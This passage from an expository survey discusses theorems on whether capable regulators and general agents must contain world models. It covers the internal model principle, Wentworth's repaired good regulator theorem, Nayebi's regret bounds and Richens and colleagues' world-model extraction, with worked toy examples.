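Wonham also proved an abstract version that uses only sets and functions, and *The internal model principle: a straightforward explanation* explains the argument. The controller and its surroundings form one deterministic system that changes in discrete time steps. The proof assumes that, while this system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. It also counts two states of the whole system as different only if they eventually lead to different controller states. Suppose two on-target states of the whole system had the same controller state. The controller would then go through the same sequence of states from both, so they would count as the same state. Each controller state therefore corresponds to only one on-target state of the whole system, and the controller's state changes match those of the whole system.

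The internal model principle depends mostly on its assumptions, which *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out and criticises.

- **A known class of disturbances.** The disturbances come from an environment with fixed dynamics, which nothing in the plant or the controller can influence. What the controller copies is therefore a part of the world that doesn't respond to its actions. The warehouse network is in a different position, since sending more robots down aisle 4 may be exactly what jams it.
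- **Exact regulation.** From every starting state, the system must eventually reach the target set and stay there for good.
- **No reaction while on target.** The controller has to ignore the plant once the error is gone. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many control strategies violate this. If there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, the controller must keep reacting to stay within the margin.
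- **Full access to the plant.** The controller receives the plant's complete state, which an animal or a robot seldom does.
- **One state of the whole for each state of the environment.** Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself, but not that it models the environment in particular.

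Their list does not include robustness to shifting parameters. That is a condition of Francis and Wonham's original theorem and of the second of Wonham's assertions, where it replaces the assumption that the controller uses error feedback.

A system can satisfy the abstract theorem without regulating anything. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood considers two clocks in different towns. Both keep good time, so each is a model of the other in the theorem's sense, but hitting one with a hammer has no effect on the other. He also retells an example from Thobani about a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, while a low one drags it down to the seabed. After that, the rock's position and its radioactivity, which decays steadily and so serves as a clock,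 are enough to work out whether the current wave is high or low. The rock therefore meets the theorem's conditions even though it doesn't control anything.

Harwood was looking for a selection theorem and concludes that the internal model principle isn't one. He adds that the controller models the environment only while things are going well, whereas an agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones presumably needs to model the bad ones too. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and that learning and adaptation remain open questions.

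### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Later in 2025, the same four researchers (Virgo and colleagues) proved a good regulator theorem that drops almost all of these assumptions. Their agent is a machine with a set of internal states. One function gives its action in each state, and another gives its next state from its current state and the latest sensor reading. The environment is a second machine that takes the agent's action and produces its own next state and a sensor reading. The observer counts some joint states of the agent and environment as good, and these form the *good set*. A *regulating set* is any non-empty part of the good set that the pair never leaves once inside it. An agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set, so it only has to succeed from some starting states.

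A thermostat with two states, ON and OFF, illustrates this. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 °C or below, "fine" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches to ON after "cold", switches to OFF after "warm", and otherwise stays as it is. The good set is every joint state with a temperature from 19 to 25 °C. If the thermostat starts in ON at 20 °C, the temperature repeatedly cycles through 21, 20, 19 and 20. The thermostat and room pass through four joint states, (ON, 20), (OFF, 21), (OFF, 20) and (ON, 19), which together form a regulating set.

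To find the thermostat's "beliefs", the observer lists the temperatures that the regulating set pairs with each thermostat state. ON then means "it is 19 or 20 degrees", and OFF means "it is 20 or 21 degrees". These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. They also change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thinks it is 19 or 20 degrees and runs the heater expects 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads "warm", it must be 21, and the thermostat switches to OFF, whose belief includes 21. If the sensor reads "fine", it must be 20, but the thermostat stays in ON, whose belief is still "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of information as long as the new belief does not exclude anything the evidence leaves open.

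This always works because the beliefs are the regulating set written in another form, so the pair never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently. Virgo and colleagues treat the good set the same way, listing for each agent state the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when every belief implies that the goal is satisfied. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs under which it always meets its goal. The theorem doesn't require the agent to ignore the plant or to see everything. The proof requires deterministic machines and discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random systems is not obvious.

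The beliefs attributed to the thermostat depend heavily on the observer's choices. The largest regulating set for the same thermostat pairs ON with every temperature from 19 to 24 and OFF with every temperature from 20 to 25. An observer who used that set would attribute much vaguer beliefs to the device. The environment in the theorem also doesn't have to be the real one. If the thermostat would also succeed in a greenhouse, an observer can equally well interpret it as having a model of the greenhouse.

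Virgo and colleagues compare this with Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting the behavior of a system, such as a thermostat, by treating it as an agent. Dennett's test is whether this gives better predictions than physics or knowledge of the system's design. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo had replaced that test with one of consistency, which asks whether a machine's physical dynamics are compatible with its having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them for a certain goal. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state.) This condition is precise, but *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that a system in general has many interpretations as an agent.

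A doorstop shows how little consistency requires. It has only one state, so its belief never changes. That belief is that the door is in one of the states from which everything stays fine. This set of states may be complicated, but nothing about the doorstop varies with the door. Virgo and colleagues say that one can interpret the doorstop as having a model, but that it isn't necessarily a good idea to take the interpretation seriously. The interpretation would presumably fail Dennett's test, since attributing beliefs to the doorstop doesn't help predict that it will stay put. At the other extreme, a detective's state changes with each clue and witness, so the beliefs that the theorem attributes to her should reflect what she really knows about the case.

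The imaginary vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, which artificial life researchers often cite as agents without models, fall between these extremes. In one of them, a light sensor on each side drives the wheel on the opposite side. When the lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle steers towards the lamp. It needs no map or memory because its steering depends mostly on its body and the physics of light. If its task is to stay near the lamp, and it succeeds, the theorem still applies. An observer might interpret a faster right wheel as the belief that the lamp is on the left, which the next sensor reading replaces. Virgo and colleagues can therefore agree that the vehicle has no model in the usual sense while maintaining that, like every good regulator, it has one in their sense.

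### What an engineer would find inside

The internal model principle supports a narrow inference about a controller's internal structure. If a controller receives only the error and holds it at exactly zero against any constant disturbance, the controller should contain something that keeps its value when the input is zero, such as the charge on a capacitor or a number in memory. If it can do the same against more complicated disturbances, it should contain something with correspondingly complicated dynamics. But we shouldn't expect to find predictions of what the controller's actions would do.

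Virgo and colleagues' theorem does not let us infer a system's inner structure from the fact that it regulates well. The theorem makes regulating equivalent to having a model in their sense, so learning that a known regulator has such a model adds nothing to what we know about its insides. The regularities that let us interpret the system as having a model may be spread across the system and its environment. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model. Inferring inner structure from good regulation would also require showing that the model is not trivial. They connect this with how closely the agent's state is "intertwined" with its environment, but leave that idea for future work.

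This gap is easy to miss when "model" is used loosely. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites the good regulator theorem for the claim that any organism capable of adaptive control must have or embody a model of its environment. It then places models on a continuum, with full simulations of states and actions at one end. The nematode worm *C. elegans* is far from that end. Its internal model mostly prescribes how it switches between movements, with a few branching points that serve as simple decisions, yet worms like it have been highly successful in evolution. An engineer who knew only that the warehouse network had a model somewhere on this continuum would not know whether to look for a map of the aisles or a few rules for switching between actions.

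## When memory must hold a model: changing tasks and limited storage

The regulators in Conant and Ashby's theorem act as soon as they learn the system's state, so they have no reason to store it. The greenhouse regulator can respond to a frost warning by running the heater, without storing the warning. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth adds a delay. His regulator receives information before it learns its task, and can later use only what it stored of that information. He proves that if the tasks vary enough and the store is as small as possible, the regulator must store the posterior distribution over the system's state given that information. He later nicknamed this result the "Gooder Regulator Theorem".

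### The repaired theorem

The system is in a state S, and the regulator receives a signal X that carries information about S. It stores a summary M of X, then loses X. A second input Y then determines the task, and the regulator chooses its action from M and Y alone. Its score depends on the state, the action and the task, but not directly on X.

Wentworth requires the regulator to achieve the highest possible expected score and M to carry as little information as that score allows. He also requires that, for any two signals with different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task.

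The proof concerns *strategies*. A strategy lists what the regulator would do in each task after a given signal. We assume for simplicity that each signal has only one best strategy.

1. Two signals with the same posterior have the same best strategy. The signal matters only through what it reveals about S, so the regulator faces the same problem after both.
2. Two signals with different posteriors have different best strategies, because the best action differs in at least one task.
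3. An optimal regulator therefore stores different summaries after signals with different posteriors. With the same summary it would have to act alike after both signals, and in at least one task that would be a mistake.
4. A regulator with minimal storage stores the same summary after signals with the same posterior. Different summaries would take up extra space without improving its score.

Each posterior therefore has exactly one summary, so M is equivalent to the posterior up to relabeling. If some signals have several best strategies, minimality replaces the simplifying assumption, because a regulator that chose different strategies for no reason would have to store more.

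### Betting on rain

Suppose that every evening a gambler sees one of four equally likely signals. Depending on the signal, the probability of rain the next day is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. In the morning, a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. By then the gambler has forgotten the signal and has only a stored summary of it.

If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the bet has even stakes, so the gambler should buy whenever rain is more likely than not. Two memory states are enough, one for "buy" and one for "don't buy". Each occurs half the time, so the memory holds 1 bit. It doesn't hold the posterior probability of rain, because 0.1 and 0.4 share one state, and 0.6 and 0.9 share the other.

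Now suppose the ticket sometimes costs 25 or 75 cents, and the gambler learns the price only in the morning.

| Probability of rain | 25-cent ticket | 50-cent ticket | 75-cent ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | leave | leave | leave |
| 0.4 | buy | leave | leave |
| 0.6 | buy | buy | leave |
| 0.9 | buy | buy | buy |

No two rows are the same, so the gambler needs four memory states, or 2 bits. If the bookmaker withdrew the 25-cent ticket, the first two rows would match and the gambler would need only 1.5 bits.

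The memory doesn't have to look like a probability. The gambler could use four coloured beads, or a note that reads "buy only the cheapest ticket". The proof matches M one-to-one with strategies as well as with posteriors, so it doesn't show whether the gambler remembers a probability and works out each bet or remembers which prices to accept. M is also just a belief about the state, so it contains information about how the environment responds to actions only if S does.

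The order of Wentworth's demands also matters. The regulator must first be optimal and only then save space. If each price comes up a third of the time, the gambler with four memory states averages 15 cents a day, and the one with the original two averages 12.5 cents. A gambler who had to pay 3 cents a day for the second bit would do better without it. Saving space must therefore matter enough to eliminate useless information, but never enough to justify dropping useful information.

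### What it costs to merge two histories

Nayebi proves a version that requires neither optimal play nor minimal storage. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. A *test* specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the observations that follow those actions will fall in the set. The actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

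The proof starts with a lemma that links regret to bad bets. Let the better bet win with probability ½ + m, where m is the *margin*, and let the agent take the worse bet with probability w. Its chance of success is

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best possible chance is ½ + m, so the agent falls short by 2mw. Dividing this by the best chance gives the regret:

regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

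When the probability of rain is 0.9, the margin m is 0.4, and a gambler who takes the worse bet one time in ten has a regret of 0.089. At a probability of 0.6, the same error rate gives a regret of only 0.033. Because the fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) grows with m, whenever the margin is at least some value γ, the probability w of taking the worse bet is at most the regret divided by c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). When a bet is close to a coin flip, low regret is almost no evidence of what the agent knows.

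Now suppose that an agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite confident bets. On some test, the probability of "yes" is at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. The agent's memory is the same in both cases, so it bets "yes" with the same probability, a. It is then wrong with probability 1 − a after the first history and a after the second, which averages to exactly ½. By the lemma, its average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2. If such merged pairs and tests come up with probability q, its overall average regret is at least

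q · c(γ)/2

For γ = 0.25, c(γ) is 2/3, so an agent with q = 0.3 has an average regret of at least 0.1. Conversely, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 has a q of at most 0.03.

Nayebi's result suits trained networks better than Wentworth's because it covers agents that make mistakes and choose at random. It also explains why a constant regulator can succeed. If nearly every test has the same answer, q is close to zero and the bound is vacuous. Nayebi therefore assumes that confident "yes" and confident "no" answers both come up reasonably often.

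The conclusion is weaker, however, because an agent can merge a 0.6 chance of rain with a 0.9 chance and lose nothing on even-stakes bets, since "rain" is the better bet both times. Nayebi has a separate theorem for recovering the probabilities themselves from bets at many different odds. The tests are also closer to quizzes than to ordinary tasks, since the bet doesn't affect the environment and the agent doesn't choose the actions that follow. Nayebi replies that any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before acting. Even so, applying the bound to the warehouse network would require showing that a network can't ship orders on time without doing well on such quizzes.

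### When two agents must have the same memory

Nayebi also derives a corollary about convergence. He gives each history a profile that records whether each test calls for a confident "yes", a confident "no" or neither. Two agents whose regret approaches zero must have the same memory, up to relabelling, if two more conditions hold. The first is minimality: neither agent's memory separates histories with the same profile. The second is completeness: whenever two profiles differ, the agents have some chance of facing a test that calls for opposite confident bets.

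The proof resembles Wentworth's but uses profiles instead of posteriors. Minimality makes each agent's memory a function of the profile, while low regret and completeness make the profile a function of the memory. We can therefore translate either agent's memory into the other's through the profile.

The memory that the agents share can be coarser than the posterior. For example, if two gamblers face only the even-stakes bet and γ is 0.05, both conditions can hold, and both gamblers end up with the same two-state memory, which merges 0.1 with 0.4. If γ is 0.25, a probability of 0.1 requires a confident "no", while 0.4 requires no confident answer either way. The two probabilities then have different profiles, but no test requires opposite confident bets on them, so completeness fails and the corollary doesn't apply.

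Nayebi suggests that results like this could help explain why different artificial networks, and even networks and brains, represent things in similar ways. That explanation relies on minimality, because without it two excellent agents could both remember everything the tests require but fill the rest of their memories with different things.

### When the agent must work out which world it is in

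Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that knows its goal but not which of several versions of the environment, or *domains*, it is in. It has to infer the domain from what happens when it acts. They prove that if two domains require incompatible actions at the same place for the same goal, an agent that is near-optimal in both must tend to arrive there with a different memory in each.

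The first step is to limit how often the agent can act wrongly at that place. Let e be the agent's shortfall from the best achievable value, r the lowest probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the place, and g the value lost there by a wrong action, discounted back to the start. The agent then acts wrongly with probability at most e/(r·g). Suppose this limit is 0.1 in both domains. The agent takes an action suited to the first domain at least 90% of the time in that domain and at most 10% of the time in the other. For a given goal, its action depends only on its memory, so the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8 in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions.

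Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent is told which arm to reach, but in one of the two domains the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Guessing would succeed half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often failed to settle on a direction at the fork. A network with access to its last three steps reached 88%, and two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. A memoryless network that received the domain as an input always succeeded.

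The researchers then tried to predict the domain from each network's activations at the fork. On the first visit, their accuracy was no better than chance. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm and come back, their accuracy was 97% to 100% for the networks with memory and still at chance for the one without.

The theorem compares an agent with one that already knows the domain, which would go straight up the correct arm and never return to the fork. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem doesn't cover these later visits. Nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work, so an agent without the domain label can't meet the theorem's standard on its first visit. The experiment illustrates well why memory helps, but it doesn't test the bound.

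A second theorem in the paper concerns world models in the fuller sense. If the memory is enough to estimate the values of a rich set of one-step "probe" goals, it is also enough to compute approximate transition probabilities. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory. But the values of the probe goals are averages over possible next states, so the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. Near-optimal behaviour on the original goals does not guarantee that the memory is enough to estimate those values.

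### Does training make memory scarce?

The bounds of Nayebi and of Yamin and colleagues only require memory to keep the information that the agent needs. A complete recording of the agent's history would satisfy both, though few people would call a recording a model. Wentworth's theorem rules out such a recording by requiring memory to be minimal, so it matters whether anything in training penalizes extra storage.

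A minimal memory would merge every pair of prompts that have the same implications for what comes next. Taken literally, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, don't meet this standard. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely leave such a model in different internal states. The states could coincide only if the network's parameters took values that have probability zero, and this remains true after training by gradient descent. The researchers found no coinciding states in billions of comparisons across six models, and they reconstructed the exact text of prompts from internal states.

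But two states can differ by an amount too small to matter. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of information that gives little weight to tiny differences, and its results look more favourable to Wentworth. During the training of a language model with 7 billion parameters, the model's representations first gained information about the text to be predicted and then lost information about the input, approaching a limit at which a representation keeps only what helps with prediction. Smaller models were less able to compress in this way. However, most of these estimates use only one token (a word or part of a word) of context, and none uses more than four, so they provide little evidence about what a model retains from much earlier in a text.

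Recurrent networks are closer to Wentworth's set-up because they must fit the whole past into a state of fixed size. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained them on a maze in which a sign at the start shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a long corridor. They also added random variables unrelated to the treasure. During training, the network's state gained information about the maze and lost information about the irrelevant variables, and this continued long after the network had learned to play perfectly. This suggests a pressure to forget irrelevant information even when forgetting it no longer improves the score.

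Despite that pressure, the networks stored far more than they needed. With four irrelevant variables, the state still carried more information about them than about the maze. A player mainly has to remember which way the sign pointed, which takes 1 bit, but the best networks carried about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits about the maze and their position in it. Lambrechts and colleagues note that these networks learn to estimate future reward, which generally takes more information than choosing the right action. What a network stores therefore depends on its training objective as well as its tasks.

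Memory systems can also keep too little information. *Belief Memory* (2026) reports that existing memory systems for language model agents store fixed conclusions drawn from uncertain evidence. Such a system might record that a user is vegetarian when the evidence makes this only 70% likely. That record is enough for choosing a restaurant tonight, but the agent would need the probability for a later task with different stakes.

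### Which distinctions the tasks require

The demand for varied tasks is also hard to meet in full. In the rain example, each additional posterior requires another price to separate it from its neighbour. A posterior for the warehouse would cover every shelf, robot and incoming order. If two such posteriors differed only about the colour of the boxes, the same actions would be best in every task the company sets, so a minimal memory would merge them. Nayebi accepts this limit, writing that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions its goals never test.

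Realistically, then, Wentworth's conclusion is that memory holds a coarsened posterior that keeps only the distinctions relevant to some task. Training on many kinds of open-ended tasks should make more distinctions relevant, but rare tasks provide weak guarantees. Suppose one test in ten concerns conveyor faults and the network's average regret over all tests is 0.01. With γ = 0.25, Nayebi's limit on q for the conveyor tests alone is 0.3, ten times the limit for the tests as a whole.

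Another problem is identifying M. *Some existing selection theorems* makes clear that the theorem justifies calling one part of a system the model only if the parts are connected as in Wentworth's diagram. A recurrent network's state is an obvious candidate. A transformer keeps internal states for every earlier position in the text, so information about the past doesn't all have to pass through a single summary.

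### Beliefs without a goal

Even when every condition holds, the system only has to store a belief. *Some existing selection theorems* lists a probability distribution as the only thing this theorem represents inside the agent, whereas its entry for coherence theorems also lists a utility function. The score that defines good performance is part of the set-up, and the regulator receives its task from outside through Y. The proof does not require the regulator to represent that score or to want it to be high.

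Suppose the rain example had a second gambler who wants to lose as much money as possible. She buys a ticket exactly when the first gambler would not, so she too needs a different strategy after each of the four signals. Her minimal memory has the same four states and encodes the same probabilities of rain, so nobody could tell from the memories alone which gambler was trying to win.

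## Recovering a world model from the choices of a general agent

The rain gambler has beliefs about the weather, but nothing she does affects it. A fuller world model also covers the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. If such an agent does well enough at goals that take many steps, somebody who sees only which action it chooses for each goal can work out roughly how the environment responds to every action in every state.

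Richens and colleagues were answering an argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that machines could behave intelligently just by perceiving and reacting. Many capable agents since then have been *model-free*, meaning that their developers trained them to act well without building in a component that predicts the environment. Accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn, so general agents would be easier to build if they didn't need them.

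### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and no built-in reward. The agent always sees the current state, and the transition function never changes. The agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is irreversible. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the transition function in which no probability is off by more than a stated amount.

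The simplest goals specify some target states or actions and when they must occur, which can be now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence, so that the agent must achieve one before the next, or as alternatives, so that achieving any one is enough. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

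The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. Richens and colleagues assume that it is competent up to some depth *n*, meaning that its chance of success on every goal of depth *n* or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so δ caps its regret. They assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are rational.

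### Finding the switching point

Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability *p* that a robot gets through a crowded warehouse aisle in one step when the network sends it from the depot. The true value is 0.3, but she can't see the warehouse. She can only give the network goals and observe its first action.

1. She writes a goal with two alternatives. In the first, the network must begin by turning on a green light, then send a robot from the depot into the aisle 100 times, with at most *k* robots getting through. In the second, it must begin with a red light, and more than *k* of the 100 robots must get through.
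2. She gives the network this goal and notes which light it turns on.
3. She repeats this with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the network first chooses green.
4. She divides that value of *k* by 100, which gives her estimate of *p*.

The lights only show which alternative the network is pursuing. In the paper, any two different actions can serve as this signal. The network never has to carry out the 100 tries, because the investigator needs to see only its first action. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of the entire transition function.

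The method works because the network cannot control what happens in a try. Between tries, it can only return the environment to the starting state. Since every state is reachable and the goal has no deadline, a good policy is certain to do this eventually. The best achievable chance is therefore the chance that 100 independent tries, each succeeding with probability *p*, give at most *k* successes for one alternative, or more than *k* for the other. With *p* = 0.3, the chances near the switch are as follows.

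| *k* | At most *k* | More than *k* | Perfect agent | Agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.296 | 0.704 | red | red |
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | red | either |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | red | either |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | green | either |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | green | either |
| 32 | 0.711 | 0.289 | green | green |

A perfect agent always chooses the likelier alternative, so it switches at *k* = 30 and the estimate is exactly 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 can give up as much as half its chance of success, so it may choose the less likely alternative, but only if that is at least half as likely as the other. At *k* = 27 it still has to choose red, since 0.296 is less than half of 0.704, and by *k* = 32 it has to choose green. It therefore first chooses green somewhere from *k* = 28 to *k* = 32, which gives an estimate within 0.02 of *p*.

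### The error bound

The guarantee that Richens and colleagues prove for every case is looser. Write *k*\* for the switching point and *N* for the number of tries. The competence assumption implies that the number of successes is at most *k*\* with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and also at least *k*\* with at least that probability. For a perfect agent this fraction is ½, so *k*\* is a median. For δ = 0.5 it is ⅓, so *k*\* can move away from the median but not far into either tail. A standard inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) then limits the distance between *k*\* and the average number of successes, *Np*, to

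√(*Np*(1 − *p*)/(1 − δ))

Dividing by *N* turns this into a limit on the error in the estimated probability. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the first action adds another, so *N* tries need a goal depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. In terms of depth, the bound is

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For 100 tries, *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, this gives an error bound of 0.065, about three times the bound in the table. If the agent were competent only up to depth 100, which leaves room for 49 tries, the bound would be about 0.09. The inequality is loose because it uses only the average and the spread of the number of successes. Richens and colleagues derive a better approximation for small δ and large *n*, in which the error shrinks like δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*.

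For any δ below 1, the error goes to zero as *n* grows. Even if an agent's chance of success may be as low as 10% of the best achievable, a probability of 0.3 can be recovered from its choices to within 0.05, provided its competence extends to depth 1,681. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a highly accurate world model to be competent at long goals, even if it often fails at them.

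But holding δ fixed while *n* grows is a very strong assumption. Suppose an agent slightly overestimates *p*, at 0.33 instead of 0.3, and has to choose between trying for 100 successes in a row and trying for 300 failures in a row. It chooses the successes because it estimates that they are likelier. The failures are actually over 600,000 times likelier, so the agent's regret on this goal is almost 1. Both outcomes are extremely improbable, but regret depends on their relative probabilities, so a small error in *p* can cause large regret on a long goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a more general result of this kind. If an agent's action depends only on the goal and the present state, and the agent isn't perfect, then no δ below 1 bounds its regret on all goals at every depth.

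The method can also miss rare events. Suppose a robot drops its parcel with probability 0.01, and the agent is competent up to depth 51 with δ = 0.1. The bound on the error is about 0.02, twice the probability of a drop. Depth 51 gives the investigator 25 tries, and the chance of no drops in 25 tries is 0.78. The agent must therefore choose "at most 0 drops" as soon as she offers it, and she estimates the probability as zero. An agent that thought drops were impossible would give the same answers to all her questions. Richens and colleagues infer that agents with limited competence may need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

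That inference depends partly on which goals the investigator uses. If the warehouse also contained a fifty-fifty event, she could offer a choice between one drop and seven fifty-fifty successes in a row, which have a chance of 0.0078. An agent that thought drops were impossible would choose the seven successes, and its chance of success would be 22% below the best achievable, more than the 10% that δ = 0.1 allows. This goal is well within depth 51, so competence on *every* goal of that depth can require more knowledge than the investigator can detect with the theorem's own questions.

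### Agents that care only about the next step

At depth 1 the bound has a zero in the denominator and gives no information. A second theorem shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof, because agents don't need a world model for *myopic* goals, which they have to achieve immediately after their first action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

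Suppose the myopic goal is to have a robot at the packing station at the next step, and the agent chooses the left-hand aisle. This shows that the left-hand aisle is at least as good as the others. The chances of success might be 0.9 on the left and 0.6 elsewhere, or 0.02 and 0.01. They might also all be equal, and the proof relies on this possibility. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so no one could rule out any probability from 0 to 1 from the agent's choices alone.

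With longer goals, the first action is only a signal, and the outcome depends on what happens later. The investigator can therefore compare a probability with a threshold she chooses, and move the threshold until the agent switches its first action. With a myopic goal, the first action produces the outcome, so she can learn only how the actions compare. An optimal myopic agent still needs to know which action is best for each set of target states. This is information about the environment, but it isn't enough to predict what any action will do.

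### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained their agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience from acting at random, with ten agents for each amount, each given different experience. They used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the example with 100 successes and 300 failures.

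Every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals at every depth, which violated the theorem's main assumption and made its bound useless. The extraction still worked, and with 10,000 steps of experience the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.032 at depth 100. With 500 steps it was 0.171 and 0.156. Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals at an average regret of 0.04, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as in the theorem. Low average regret seems to be what matters in practice, and Nayebi's bounds on memory cover that case, though the theorem doesn't.

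The agent that overestimates *p* suggests why extreme regret did so little harm. Its regret is almost 1 on the choice between 100 successes and 300 failures, but its switching point still shows that it puts *p* at about 0.33, which is off by only 0.03.

This experiment is much weaker evidence about whether agents *acquire* world models, because these agents were designed to have one. They estimated the transition function from their experience and planned with it. The extraction algorithm had no access to that estimate, so the experiment does show that an outsider can recover a model from choices alone. Most of the remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03. This would also explain why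 increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031.

### How much the theorem assumes

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, think the theorem's assumption is valid but that its class of goals "feels unnatural". They regard succeeding at these goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Few people would ask a warehouse network to get at most 30 robots out of 100 through an aisle. In the theorem's goal language, this request is a list of more than 10²⁵ alternative sequences.

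*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to other kinds of agent and environment, and also points out that the goals in the proof do not require the agent to move around intelligently. The goals have no deadline, so an agent wandering at random will eventually return to the right state. The only hard part is the first step, where the agent has to judge which of two events is more likely. The proof therefore tests the agent's judgement of probabilities, much as the bookmaker's prices test the rain gambler's.

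Richens and colleagues assume competence on all goals up to depth *n* only for simplicity, and the proof needs just a small set of these goals for each transition. They expect many other sets of simple tasks to work too, and their second algorithm already uses a different set. If so, an agent might learn a full world model from a modest range of training tasks, and could then in principle handle tasks it had never met. They suggest this as a possible explanation for abilities that large AI models develop without being trained for them. The conjecture is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that the tasks companies train on form a sufficient set.

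Harwood and colleagues' own result indicates that recovering a world model depends heavily on the agent's generality, because an agent can be perfect at one task while its policy reveals very little about the environment. They consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function, and an observer who at first regards all transition functions as equally likely. With *S* states and *A* actions, there are *A* to the power *S* policies that choose an action from the present state alone, and each is equally likely to be the best. Learning which one is best therefore gives the observer exactly *S* log₂ *A* bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities.

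The theorem's contrapositive is also useful, and less controversial. If an environment is too complicated or too poorly observed for anyone to learn its transition function, then no agent can be reliably competent at long goals in it. Richens and colleagues express this as "no model-free path to general agents". The theorem doesn't rule out producing a general agent by model-free training, but it implies that any training method that succeeds has also given the agent the information in a world model. Developers therefore can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model by choosing not to build one explicitly.

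Even this model can leave out causal relationships that people expect a world model to include. Suppose an alarm and a conveyor stoppage always begin at the same step. The transition function gives the probability that both will happen, but it doesn't determine whether the alarm stops the conveyor or the stoppage sets off the alarm. An agent can be optimal for every goal in this environment without knowing which causes the other. If somebody disconnected the alarm, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

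### Whether the agent "contains" the model

Strictly, the theorem shows that an agent's policy determines an approximate transition function, so in the terms of this reference the agent has an implicit world model. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and its other title uses "contain" instead of "need". Either verb could suggest more than the theorem shows. "Need" could suggest that the agent relies on the model when it acts, and "contain" could suggest that the model is somewhere inside the agent.

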